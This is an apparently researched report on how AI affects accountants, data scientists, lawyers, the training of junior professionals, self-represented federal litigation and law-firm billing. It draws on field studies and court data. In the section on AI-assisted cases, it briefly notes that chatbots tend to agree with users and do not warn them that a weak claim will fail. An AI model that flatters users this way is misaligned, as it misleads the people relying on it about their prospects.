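The most detailed figures on accountants come from a field study that did not assign AI at random. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and studied records from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, spent 8.5 per cent less time on routine processing and kept records with 12 per cent more detail (Murray, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*). They also served 55 per cent more clients a week and billed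 21 per cent more hours (PYMNTS, *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*).

These figures probably overstate the effect of AI. Accountants with many clients have more reason to buy the software, so some of the difference may have existed before they bought it. Longer hours also explain part of the difference. If the two figures describe the same accountants, those with AI served about 28 per cent more clients per billed hour (1.55 / 1.21 = 1.28). Their additional clients may have come from other accountants, in which case total demand for accountants did not rise.

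In the registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie acknowledge that firms chose for themselves whether to use AI, and plan an experiment with about 300 accountants to deal with this problem. *The use of AI in accounting tasks*, another registered experiment, varies both access to AI and the type of task. It was due to end in May 2026.

Senior accountants gained more from AI than junior ones. They stepped in when the software's stated confidence was low, while juniors more often accepted output marked as uncertain. However, the software mainly did bookkeeping. Murray reports that audit, valuation and tax strategy were largely unaffected by AI in 2025, so the results have little bearing on the more expert work of auditors and tax advisers.

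### Professionals working with an agent

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists use the same AI agent. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task that a large American software company had used to hire data scientists. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute and explain what it could and couldn't show.

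Given the task without further guidance, the agent trains a model to predict labels that it made up itself. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would predict the label almost perfectly because it had learned the agent's rule, but its predictions would provide no evidence about who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had made this basic mistake.

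Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Those with more data science expertise tended to break up the problem, question the agent's assumptions and finish less of the task. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better.

Twenty people are too few to establish a general pattern, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Microsoft, which owns the agent's developer, funded the research. The time limit also disadvantaged careful workers, since job applicants had several days for the same task. Still, an employer who judged people by how much work they completed under a tight deadline would have preferred those who understood it least.

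### Who gains more

These studies disagree about whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more.

| Study | Who gained more | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Weaker students, in quality | Drafting standard legal documents |
| Harvard Business School | Bottom-half consultants | Product development and marketing |
| Murray | Senior accountants | Bookkeeping with software that flags uncertainty |
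| Ma and colleagues | Experts, in avoiding invalid work | An ambiguous data problem, with an agent |

Other trials also found that AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong workers. In Merali's earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a trial with 300 professional translators, lower-skilled translators gained four times as much from more powerful models as higher-skilled ones did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that Vincent AI sped up weaker law students more than stronger ones. Rinehart reports that among 5,179 customer support staff, AI raised the productivity of novices by about 34 per cent but did little for experienced staff.

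According to Rinehart, AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers on tasks it does well and can widen it on tasks at the limit of its ability. A weak worker can submit a usable draft and get most of the benefit, but a draft with a serious mistake benefits people who can find the mistake. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI levels performance under a tight time limit and helps experts more when there is no limit. An expert with more time can keep improving a draft after a novice has run out of ideas.

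If this is right, levelling should spread to more tasks as AI improves. The existing trials may slightly overstate levelling, because a student whose work already earns nearly full marks has little room to improve on a fixed grading scale.

### What levelling means for the value of expertise

When AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers on a task, an employer gains less by hiring a stronger worker to do it. Suppose that, without AI, a top-half consultant's work scores 5 and a bottom-half consultant's scores 4, a difference of 25 per cent. If AI raises the first score by 11 per cent and the second by 31 per cent, as in the Boston Consulting Group trial, the scores become 5.55 and 5.24, a difference of 6 per cent. If the consultants did only this kind of task, the firm would have much less reason to pay extra for the better one.

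AI assistance could lower the pay of a new associate whose main advantage is drafting well. Choi and Schwarcz suggest that AI may reduce inequality between elite and non-elite lawyers. A partner's pay is less at risk, because drafting a standard agreement is one of the parts of the job that requires less expertise. The partner may even benefit if cheaper associates can produce the same drafts.

The legal trials compare stronger and weaker law students. They do not compare lawyers with people who have no legal training, so a narrower gap among the students does not show that a purchasing manager with AI could draft a contract as well as a lawyer. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay falls sharply when outsiders can do the job, so a trial that included them would be more informative. Ma and colleagues included people from outside data science, and those with less expertise in it were the ones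 who struggled to evaluate the agent's work.

The trials also cover only a small part of what professionals do. No participant had to win a client or persuade one to accept unwelcome advice. A strong lawyer whose drafts are no longer much better than a colleague's may still be better at those things, or may use the time saved to take on harder cases. The premium for the best lawyers overall could therefore rise even if AI narrows the gap between lawyers on one task.

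### From faster tasks to billed hours

The largest time saving in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues was 37 per cent. If lawyers at the largest firms in Remus and Levy's billing data spent 37 per cent less time on document review, drafting, due diligence and research, their billed hours would fall by only about 4 per cent. If they also spent 37 per cent less time on legal analysis and strategy, the total reduction would be about 14 per cent.

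Those estimates are probably too low for current AI, because the legal trials used models from 2023 to 2025. If Merali's figure of 8 per cent a year also applied to legal work, a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 63 minutes with it would take about 53 minutes after two more years of progress. An agent that did most of the task by itself could save far more time.

Other differences between the trials and legal practice could make the time savings smaller. Experienced lawyers often start from a document they have used before, so they may have less time to save than a student who starts from nothing. They may also check the AI's output more carefully than a student in an experiment, because they are responsible for any errors.

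Saving time on one task may not save time on the rest of the job. Rinehart describes a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, in which those who used an AI tool spent 31 per cent less time on email but no less time in meetings. Workers could handle their own email differently, but shortening meetings required other people to change too. Much of a lawyer's work similarly depends on clients, opponents and courts.

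None of these trials measured effects on prices, so they do not show how much of the saving would reach clients or how many more matters clients would bring.

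## Whether beginners still become experts when AI does the routine work

The law students who drafted contracts faster with GPT-4 also got less practice at drafting. Junior lawyers learn partly by doing routine work, so if agents take it over, firms may eventually run short of people who can judge what the agents produce.

### Who pays for training

Most of what a junior lawyer learns is useful at any firm. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers are reluctant to pay for such training, because a competitor can hire the trained worker without paying for the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that professional firms solved this by recovering the cost before the junior knew enough to be worth poaching. A law firm, for example, bills a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for contract review. The associate accepts less pay than the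 work would justify in exchange for the training.

If an agent reviews the contracts, the associate can no longer pay for training by doing that work. The firm would have to cover that cost on top of what it spends on recruiting. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) puts the cost of one law firm's student recruitment at nearly $500,000 a year in lawyers' time and expenses, before the students billed an hour.

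Other ways of paying for training have problems too. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Garicano noted that lenders can't repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying. If a firm took a share of an associate's future earnings instead, the associate would have less reason to work hard. Football clubs can recover the cost of training a player because the club that buys the player pays them a transfer fee, but law firms have no such system. Governments can also share the cost, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90 per cent of wages during certified training.

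Every firm needs trained lawyers, but each can save money by letting the others train them. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue in *The training crisis* that all the competitors in the legal market are using up the supply of trained lawyers.

### When training still pays

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model a master and an apprentice who has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later. The master teaches slowly, so the apprentice always gains more by staying than by leaving with what they already know. AI raises the floor (how much an apprentice must know before they add anything) and may also raise the ceiling (what a fully trained person can produce with AI). Rayo calls this a race between the floor and the ceiling in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

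The result depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, writes it as

R = value of an expert working with AI / value of AI working alone

If R is greater than Euler's number (about 2.718), training is always at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. In a later version, Garicano and Rayo compare the trained graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

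A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained associate produces V a year, training lasts T years, and the firm keeps everything the associate produces until it ends. Both sides discount future income at a rate r. With t years of training left, the prospect of earning V later is worth the same as earning V × e^(−rt) from now on. An associate who could already produce more than that would leave, so the firm lets the associate's output grow only at the rate r. Discounted back to the start, each year of training is then worth V × e^(−rT) to the firm, and its total gain is

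T × V × e^(−rT)

The gain is largest when training lasts T = 1/r years, which is ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The associate then starts by producing V/e, or 37 per cent of full output, because the firm teaches the basics quickly and the rest slowly.

Now suppose that anyone who knows less than the AI adds nothing. An agent that can produce 30 per cent of V makes no difference, because associates pass that level almost at once. If the agent can produce half of V, so that R is 2, associates must start at that level. Training shrinks to about seven years and the firm's gain falls by 6 per cent. If the agent can produce 80 per cent of V, training lasts just over two years and the gain falls by about half.

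A ratio below e therefore doesn't end training by itself. A firm still gains from taking on juniors as long as the remaining benefit covers the cost of recruiting and teaching them, so firms with high recruitment costs would be the first to stop.

Garicano told Epoch AI that he knew of no measurements of the ratio. In Merali's trial, the best AI models scored higher on their own than people using AI did, which is a discouraging hint. But the tasks were short, and a grade is not the same as the value of the work. The model also assumes that AI takes over the easier tasks first. Garicano accepts that training would work differently if AI did the hard tasks and anyone could correct its mistakes.

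### Who juniors learn from

Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that training could get worse even if firms hired as many juniors as before. In Ide's model, novices pick up tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, by working alongside an expert, and they become as good as that expert. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices can't accept a wage below zero to win a place, so all they can offer in return is their work.

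When machines do more of that work, the best experts each hire fewer novices. The other novices find jobs with less skilled experts, who can now afford to hire them. Output rises at first, but the next generation learns from worse teachers and passes on less to its own juniors. If an elite law firm took 60 graduates instead of 100 and smaller firms hired the other 40, employment figures would not change. Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

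AI could also have the opposite effect. If it cut the time a partner needs to supervise each matter, the best partners could take on more matters and more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, perhaps because current AI saves too little of experts' time.

In the basic model, all routine work is equally good training, which seems doubtful in law. An associate probably learns a lot from the first ten confidentiality agreements and very little from the next two hundred. If agents took over mainly the repetitive work, juniors would lose a smaller share of their training than of their hours, though the firm would still lose the fees for that work.

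### A trial of learning with AI

Whether AI stops juniors learning is a separate question from whether firms will pay to train them. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested the first question with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota. The students worked through four stages in one session of about three hours and earned more if they did well.

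| Stage | Time limit | Group with AI from the start | Group with AI only for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

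The rule concerned restrictions that still apply to goods after someone resells them. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains that the first group uploaded the sources to Gemini, asked it to state the rule, checked its answer against the sources and asked it about anything unclear.

Once they lost access to AI, these students did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and better on the second memo. The researchers had predicted that they would do worse because they would not have absorbed the material. Their advantage on the second memo disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over.

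Another possible explanation is that the students who had used AI had better notes. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, students could look at their first memo while writing the second. Adjusting for the quality of the first memo can't separate better notes from better understanding. Students answered the multiple-choice questions without notes, so those results could separate the two, but Bednar and colleagues report only that AI did no harm there.

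A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages and that these students' average time of 69 minutes suggested they had enough. But an average so close to the limit could equally mean that many were short of time. Schwarcz agreed that time was meant to matter, since lawyers work to deadlines. The result is therefore more relevant to an associate with an hour to prepare than to one with a week to read the cases.

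Students in the trial also received the sources and a sequence of small tasks, and Schwarcz thinks this structure may be one reason AI helped. A partner might just ask for a memo. An associate who gave that whole assignment to an agent would skip the reading and checking that the trial required.

When everyone used AI to revise the second memo, weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted small changes in wording that made careful analysis less precise. But no group revised without AI, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the decline AI caused. Because grading involves some luck, a memo that got a generous grade the first time would tend to score lower the second time even if AI had no effect.

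Schwarcz still bans AI for first-year students, because the trial provides no evidence about long-term skills.

### Skill after months of using AI

Medicine has longer studies, particularly of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study of how doctors who routinely used such software performed without it. They found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez treats this drop as a warning sign, not proof, because other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods.

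Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods. The six experienced doctors' results did not differ significantly between any of the periods.

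The Norwegian result is imprecise, and is consistent with the less experienced doctors' detection rate falling as low as about 27 per cent or rising as high as about 39 per cent. These doctors also had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last periods, which might have improved their detection anyway. The trial can't show whether AI slowed their learning because it had no comparison group that practised without AI.

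Some evidence suggests that AI can teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Garicano told Epoch AI that customer support staff seemed to keep some of what they had learned from an AI assistant after it was switched off.

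The Minnesota and Polish results can both be right because they concern different kinds of learning. The law students used AI for about an hour to understand one rule, and had to check its explanation. The doctors used it for much longer, and the software did part of the looking for them, so the skill at risk was noticing a small growth without help. An associate who asks an agent to explain a statute is like the students. An associate who reads only the clauses an agent has flagged is closer to the doctors, and gets little practice at finding clauses the agent has missed.

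### New ways to train juniors

Ropes & Gray, a large American law firm, lets first-year associates spend about 400 hours a year learning and experimenting with AI, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). These hours count towards the associates' annual target and make up roughly a fifth of it, but the firm doesn't charge clients for them. It has extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. In its American offices, 25 teams of junior lawyers and summer recruits competed to build AI tools for real work.

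If the firm could otherwise have collected $400 for each of those hours, the scheme would cost it $160,000 per associate per year. The cost is lower if agents have already taken over the work that would have filled the time. Either way, the firm is now paying for training that clients used to fund. LawFuel does not report how the scheme affected the associates' legal skills, and learning to build an AI tool may not teach them when to advise a client against a deal.

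Another approach is to have juniors supervise AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career path in which a new employee starts with the cases an AI voice agent can't handle, then checks its work and eventually manages the operation. Garicano suggests that professional firms could similarly train juniors, though fewer of them, by having them review AI's output.

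But people have to know more than the AI to correct it, so they need to know more as agents improve. In Choi and Xie's accounting study, juniors more often accepted entries that the software had marked as uncertain. A firm could ask associates to review a contract themselves before seeing the agent's version, which would give them practice and show them what they had missed. Few clients would pay for the same review twice, however, so the firm would again bear the cost.

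No study yet shows whether someone who trains this way for five years acquires a senior lawyer's judgement. The Minnesota trial lasted an afternoon, and the Norwegian one followed its less experienced doctors for about two years on a single task. Associates who joined firms in 2026, as legal agents came into wider use, will not have five years' experience until 2031. By then it may be hard to find lawyers who trained without AI to compare them with. Judgement is also hard to grade, because when a client walks away from a deal on a lawyer's advice, nobody finds out how the deal would have gone.

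## Court filings and household spending on lawyers

People with legal problems can use the same AI models that junior lawyers use. Some use them instead of paying a lawyer, while others pursue claims they would otherwise have dropped. Lawyers lose fees only from the first group. American federal courts record whether each party has a lawyer, so researchers can count how many people now represent themselves.

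### Hiring a lawyer, going alone or dropping the claim

In the model by Zhang and colleagues, going to court alone, which lawyers call self-representation or appearing *pro se*, is the best choice when the value of the claim lies between two limits:

lower limit = drafting effort / chance of winning alone

upper limit = (lawyer's fee − drafting effort) / (chance of winning with a lawyer − chance of winning alone)

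AI that makes drafting easier lowers the smallest claim that people will bring without a lawyer and raises the largest. Self-representation therefore grows to include some people who would not have gone to court and others who would have hired a lawyer. In the earlier example, AI moved the limits to $5,000 and $21,250, and everyone with a claim above about $14,300 would otherwise have hired a lawyer. If claims were spread evenly between the limits, 57 per cent of the people representing themselves would be new to the courts and 43 per cent would otherwise have hired lawyers.

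### Self-represented cases since 2022

From fiscal 2005 to 2022, between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent of non-prisoner civil cases in 89 federal districts had a self-represented party. The share was 11.6 per cent in fiscal 2022, which ended two months before the release of ChatGPT, and 16.8 per cent in fiscal 2025.

The raw national totals show the opposite trend, a fall in the share of self-represented cases, because of one district in northern Florida where several hundred thousand people, most of them without lawyers, sued over 3M's earplugs. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (2025) lists 54,675 self-represented cases out of 241,714 in fiscal 2024, or 23 per cent. The U.S. Courts table for fiscal 2025 lists 41,788 out of 249,782, or 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out that district, along with four in US territories.

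They compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts to separate the effect of AI from other changes. A new filing fee or a backlog would affect both groups, while prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. Relative to prisoners' petitions, the self-represented share of other cases rose by 0.3 percentage points by 2023, 1.5 by 2024 and 6.6 by 2025. The last figure is larger than the unadjusted rise of 5.2 points mainly because the prisoners' share fell. That share was already declining gradually before ChatGPT, and adjusting for the earlier trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

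Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. They already filed about nine in ten of their petitions without a lawyer, so AI could not have raised that share much even if every prisoner had used it. Most of the estimated increase came in a single year. That is consistent with the growth in ChatGPT's weekly users, from about 150 million in fiscal 2024 to 490 million in fiscal 2025, but also with anything else that changed for civilians and not for prisoners in 2025.

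Zhang and colleagues work for an AI evaluation company, but the court records are public and academics have found much the same increase. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted an average of 23,210 self-represented cases a year before 2023 and 41,490 in fiscal 2025. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 cases for 2026 as of May.

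*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT to 16.9 per cent afterwards. The second figure is close to the 16.8 per cent figure partly by coincidence, because it counts only plaintiffs and is an average over almost three years. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the share was 22.3 per cent.

Economic hardship could also lead more people to represent themselves in court. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt and notes that self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession. But that increase was nearly 13 per cent over six years, compared with 86 per cent over three years in the 89 districts. Self-represented proceedings in Australia's Federal Court rose similarly,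 from 477 to 861 in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), although the court did not attribute the rise to AI.

### Which cases people bring alone

If cheaper drafting is the cause, self-representation should have risen most where plaintiffs have to write a lot themselves.

| Type of federal case | Self-represented plaintiffs, 2010–22 average | Self-represented plaintiffs, 2025 |
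|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Labour | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

A civil rights plaintiff has to describe what happened and connect it to the law. People appealing a Social Security decision can usually find a representative, whose fee the law caps, so they have less reason to write their own appeal. Zhang and colleagues also found that filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers generally may not appear.

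The pattern is less clear in proportional terms. The self-represented share rose by about 60 per cent in contract cases and by less than 50 per cent in civil rights cases. If few people brought a type of case without a lawyer before AI, the self-represented share can double and still rise by only a few percentage points.

Shah and Levy's comparison has the same weakness. They divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" according to how often people represented themselves before AI, and found that the self-represented share then rose sharply in simple cases and barely moved in complex ones. But they also report docket entries, the filings and orders in each case, per court and per case. Dividing the per-court figure by the per-case figure implies that by mid-2025 the number of self-represented cases per court had grown by about 88 per cent in the simple group and 80 per cent in the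 complex group.

Much of the growth in complex cases may come from Vermont, where self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all the new cases came from people asking the court to make the immigration service decide their delayed applications. Shah and Levy reproduce an online guide whose author drafted the claim with Microsoft Copilot and paid a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. The court counts such a case as self-represented even though a lawyer earned a fee. If the full service would have cost $3,000, the lawyer would need to do twenty reviews to earn as much.

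The complaints themselves are more direct evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran 200 federal complaints from each year through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5 per cent of those from 2025 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Their sample over-represents lawyers' complaints, so some of the AI users were lawyers. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI. The increase was steepest among people without lawyers, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

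A person who used AI to write a complaint might have gone to court without it. Tashea says that "everyone's using AI to write everything" and that nobody has yet shown that AI leads to cases that would not otherwise have come to court. Still, the timing of the increase, its spread across states and the AI-written text in complaints together make it likely that AI caused much of it.

### Cases that lawyers may have lost

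If people were replacing their lawyers with AI, cases with lawyers on both sides should have become less common, but whether they did depends on the year the comparison starts from.

| Non-prisoner cases in the 89 districts | Change from 2022 to 2025 | Change from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With a self-represented party | +86% | +62% |
| With lawyers on both sides | +21% | −3% |

There were about 20 per cent fewer represented cases in 2022 than in 2019, so growth measured from 2022 includes the recovery from that fall. Between 2019 and 2025, self-represented cases rose by nearly 16,000 while represented cases fell by about 6,000. If the whole fall came from people switching to representing themselves, they would account for roughly 40 per cent of the increase in self-represented cases, and the rest would be new cases. But nobody knows how many represented cases there would have been without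 AI. If the number would have grown, more people may have switched.

Cohen-Sasson finds no clear evidence that AI displaced lawyers. Civil rights cases increased both with and without lawyers. Among other statutory claims, cases with lawyers declined, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release.

Trends among defendants also suggest that most of the increase in self-representation came from new claims. People who are sued can't drop the case, so AI would add to the number of self-represented defendants mostly by persuading some of them not to hire a lawyer. In Shah and Levy's data, cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from an average of 4,650 a year before ChatGPT to 3,896 in 2025, while those in which only the plaintiff was self-represented almost doubled, to 39,167. This is weak evidence, however, because defendants may have more to lose than plaintiffs and may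 be less willing to rely on a chatbot.

Cohen-Sasson also looked at fee waivers, which let people who can't afford the filing fee sue without paying it in advance. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Since the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew, these figures imply that the number with a waiver rose by about 31 per cent and the number without one by about 72 per cent. Plaintiffs who paid the fee are more likely to have been able to afford a lawyer, so some of them may be people who would otherwise have hired one. But the federal fee is only $405, and many people who can pay that could not pay a lawyer $10,000.

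### Household spending on legal services

American households did not cut their total spending on lawyers. Zhang and colleagues compared government estimates of household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, with the trend from 2010 to 2019, when spending fell by about 0.3 per cent a year. Spending in 2025 was 12.1 per cent above that trend.

Most of the increase came before generative AI. Spending was 8.7 per cent above the trend in 2021 and 8.9 per cent above it in 2022. The gap fell to 6.6 per cent in 2023 and was 6.9 per cent in 2024, before jumping in 2025. These figures imply that real spending was only about 2 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2022.

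National spending is also too large for lost court cases to show up in it. If each of the roughly 18,000 additional self-represented cases in 2025 had cost a lawyer a $10,000 fee, the total loss would be about $180 million, less than 0.2 per cent of what households spend on legal services. The figures rule out a collapse in household demand for lawyers, but lawyers who handle one type of case could still have suffered a large loss.

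### How AI-assisted cases fare

Cohen-Sasson looked for complaints with three features of AI-written prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court form, the share with these features was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other self-represented complaints from the same period. But courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged cases and 53.6 per cent of the others. Of the flagged cases, 47.8 per cent ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0 per cent of the others. Flagged plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of judgments and others won 8.4 per cent, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, so the first figure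 represents about three wins. All these results exclude pending cases.

Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes. Among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before ChatGPT's release and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent, and self-represented parties still won fewer than 1 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Cohen-Sasson compared flagged complaints with others from the same years, whereas Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT. Flagged complaints made up about a sixth of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared. If their dismissal rate was 7.5 points higher than that of the rest, they would raise the overall rate by only about one point, which Shah and Levy would have trouble distinguishing from normal variation.

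Flagged cases may do worse because AI writes bad complaints or because it encourages people to bring weak claims. A chatbot can produce fluent legal prose without including the specific facts that a federal complaint needs. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI also removes two things that used to stop weak cases, the effort of writing a complaint and a lawyer's warning that it would fail. Chatbots tend to agree with their users instead. If AI mainly attracts weaker claims, a higher dismissal rate does not show that it harmed anyone's case, since the same claims might have failed with a lawyer.

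AI has harmed some cases. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma worker whose AI-supported motion accused his employer's lawyers of making false claims but cited fictitious cases. The court fined him $500. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI's help, and had her whole case thrown out. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) identifies lack of procedural knowledge as a separate obstacle for people without lawyers, so a model that scores well on legal reasoning may still leave them unprepared for court.

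More filings produce more successes even when the success rate stays the same. Self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, an increase of about 2,000 a year. The records don't show how much these litigants received, and some may have settled for very little.

### Unmet demand and small firms

These results suggest that many people had claims they wanted to pursue but no lawyer. Of the freely written complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged, 79.4 per cent came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2 per cent of the unflagged ones. So the increase does not come only from a few habitual litigants suing more often.

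Price is only one reason people go without a lawyer. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to sue four universities that had rejected his son, according to Law360 Pulse. None took the cases, some because they did not want to face much richer opponents. Zhong and his son drafted the complaints with AI and have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. Their suits took no client from a lawyer and created work for lawyers defending the universities. Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that self-represented employment suits, which also give defence lawyers work, rose by 49 per cent in a year.

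Unmet demand is probably larger outside the federal courts. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92 per cent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 per cent of tenants, according to Stanford Law School. If tenants like these use AI, it will not replace a lawyer in most cases. But a tenant who uses AI to contest an eviction increases lawyers' income only if the landlord's lawyer has to do more work or the tenant pays for some advice.

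Small law firms could still be losing work that does not show up in any of these figures. State and local courts handle over 90 per cent of American litigation, and much of small firms' work never reaches a court. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a will, check a lease or answer a debt collector's letter leaves no court record. Total household spending could also hold steady while small firms lose simple matters and other firms gain more expensive ones.

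To measure the fees lawyers lose to AI, researchers would need small firms' records of enquiries and new clients, or they would need to ask people who used AI whether they had planned to hire a lawyer. Stanford University (2026) describes a project with the Los Angeles court to find out which AI and digital services help court users, and under what conditions. The project could show whether AI helps tenants keep their homes, but to learn whether lawyers lost any fees, researchers would need to ask tenants what they would have done without AI.

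## Law-firm hours, rates and fees

A company facing a lawsuit or buying a competitor will rarely do without a lawyer, so AI is more likely to change what it pays. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to six hours, a bill at $600 an hour falls from $6,000 to $3,600, while a fixed fee of $6,000 doesn't change. To keep collecting $6,000, a firm that bills by the hour would have to charge $1,000 an hour:

rate needed = old rate × old hours / new hours

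That is an increase of two-thirds. It would take about six years at 9 per cent a year, roughly the growth the largest American firms achieved in 2025.

### What a lawyer may bill for

A firm can't avoid the problem by billing ten hours for six hours of work. The American Bar Association, the national body for US lawyers, advised in 1993 that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for time they actually spend. A lawyer who reuses a document from an earlier case, for example, can't charge the new client for the hours it originally took to write.

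The association applied the same rule to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool and an hour checking the draft may bill for an hour and a quarter, even if writing it without AI would have taken a day. Under the opinion, charging the same fixed fee may also be unreasonable if AI makes a task much faster. These opinions are only advisory, but the states' binding rules also generally require fees to be reasonable. Nothing in them stops a firm from raising its hourly rate if the client agrees, so how firms and clients share the benefits of AI depends on the rates they negotiate.

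The first hours that AI saves may not reduce a law firm's fees, because clients were not paying for them. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which uses data from 184 firms, found that firms collect only 85.6 per cent of the value of associates' time at the rates clients have agreed to. An associate who records ten hours at $600 therefore brings in $5,136. If AI eliminates the 1.44 hours that the firm would have written off, the firm collects the same amount for 8.56 hours of work, and the client's bill doesn't change. If AI saves more time than that, a firm that bills by the hour loses fees.

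### Revenue since 2025

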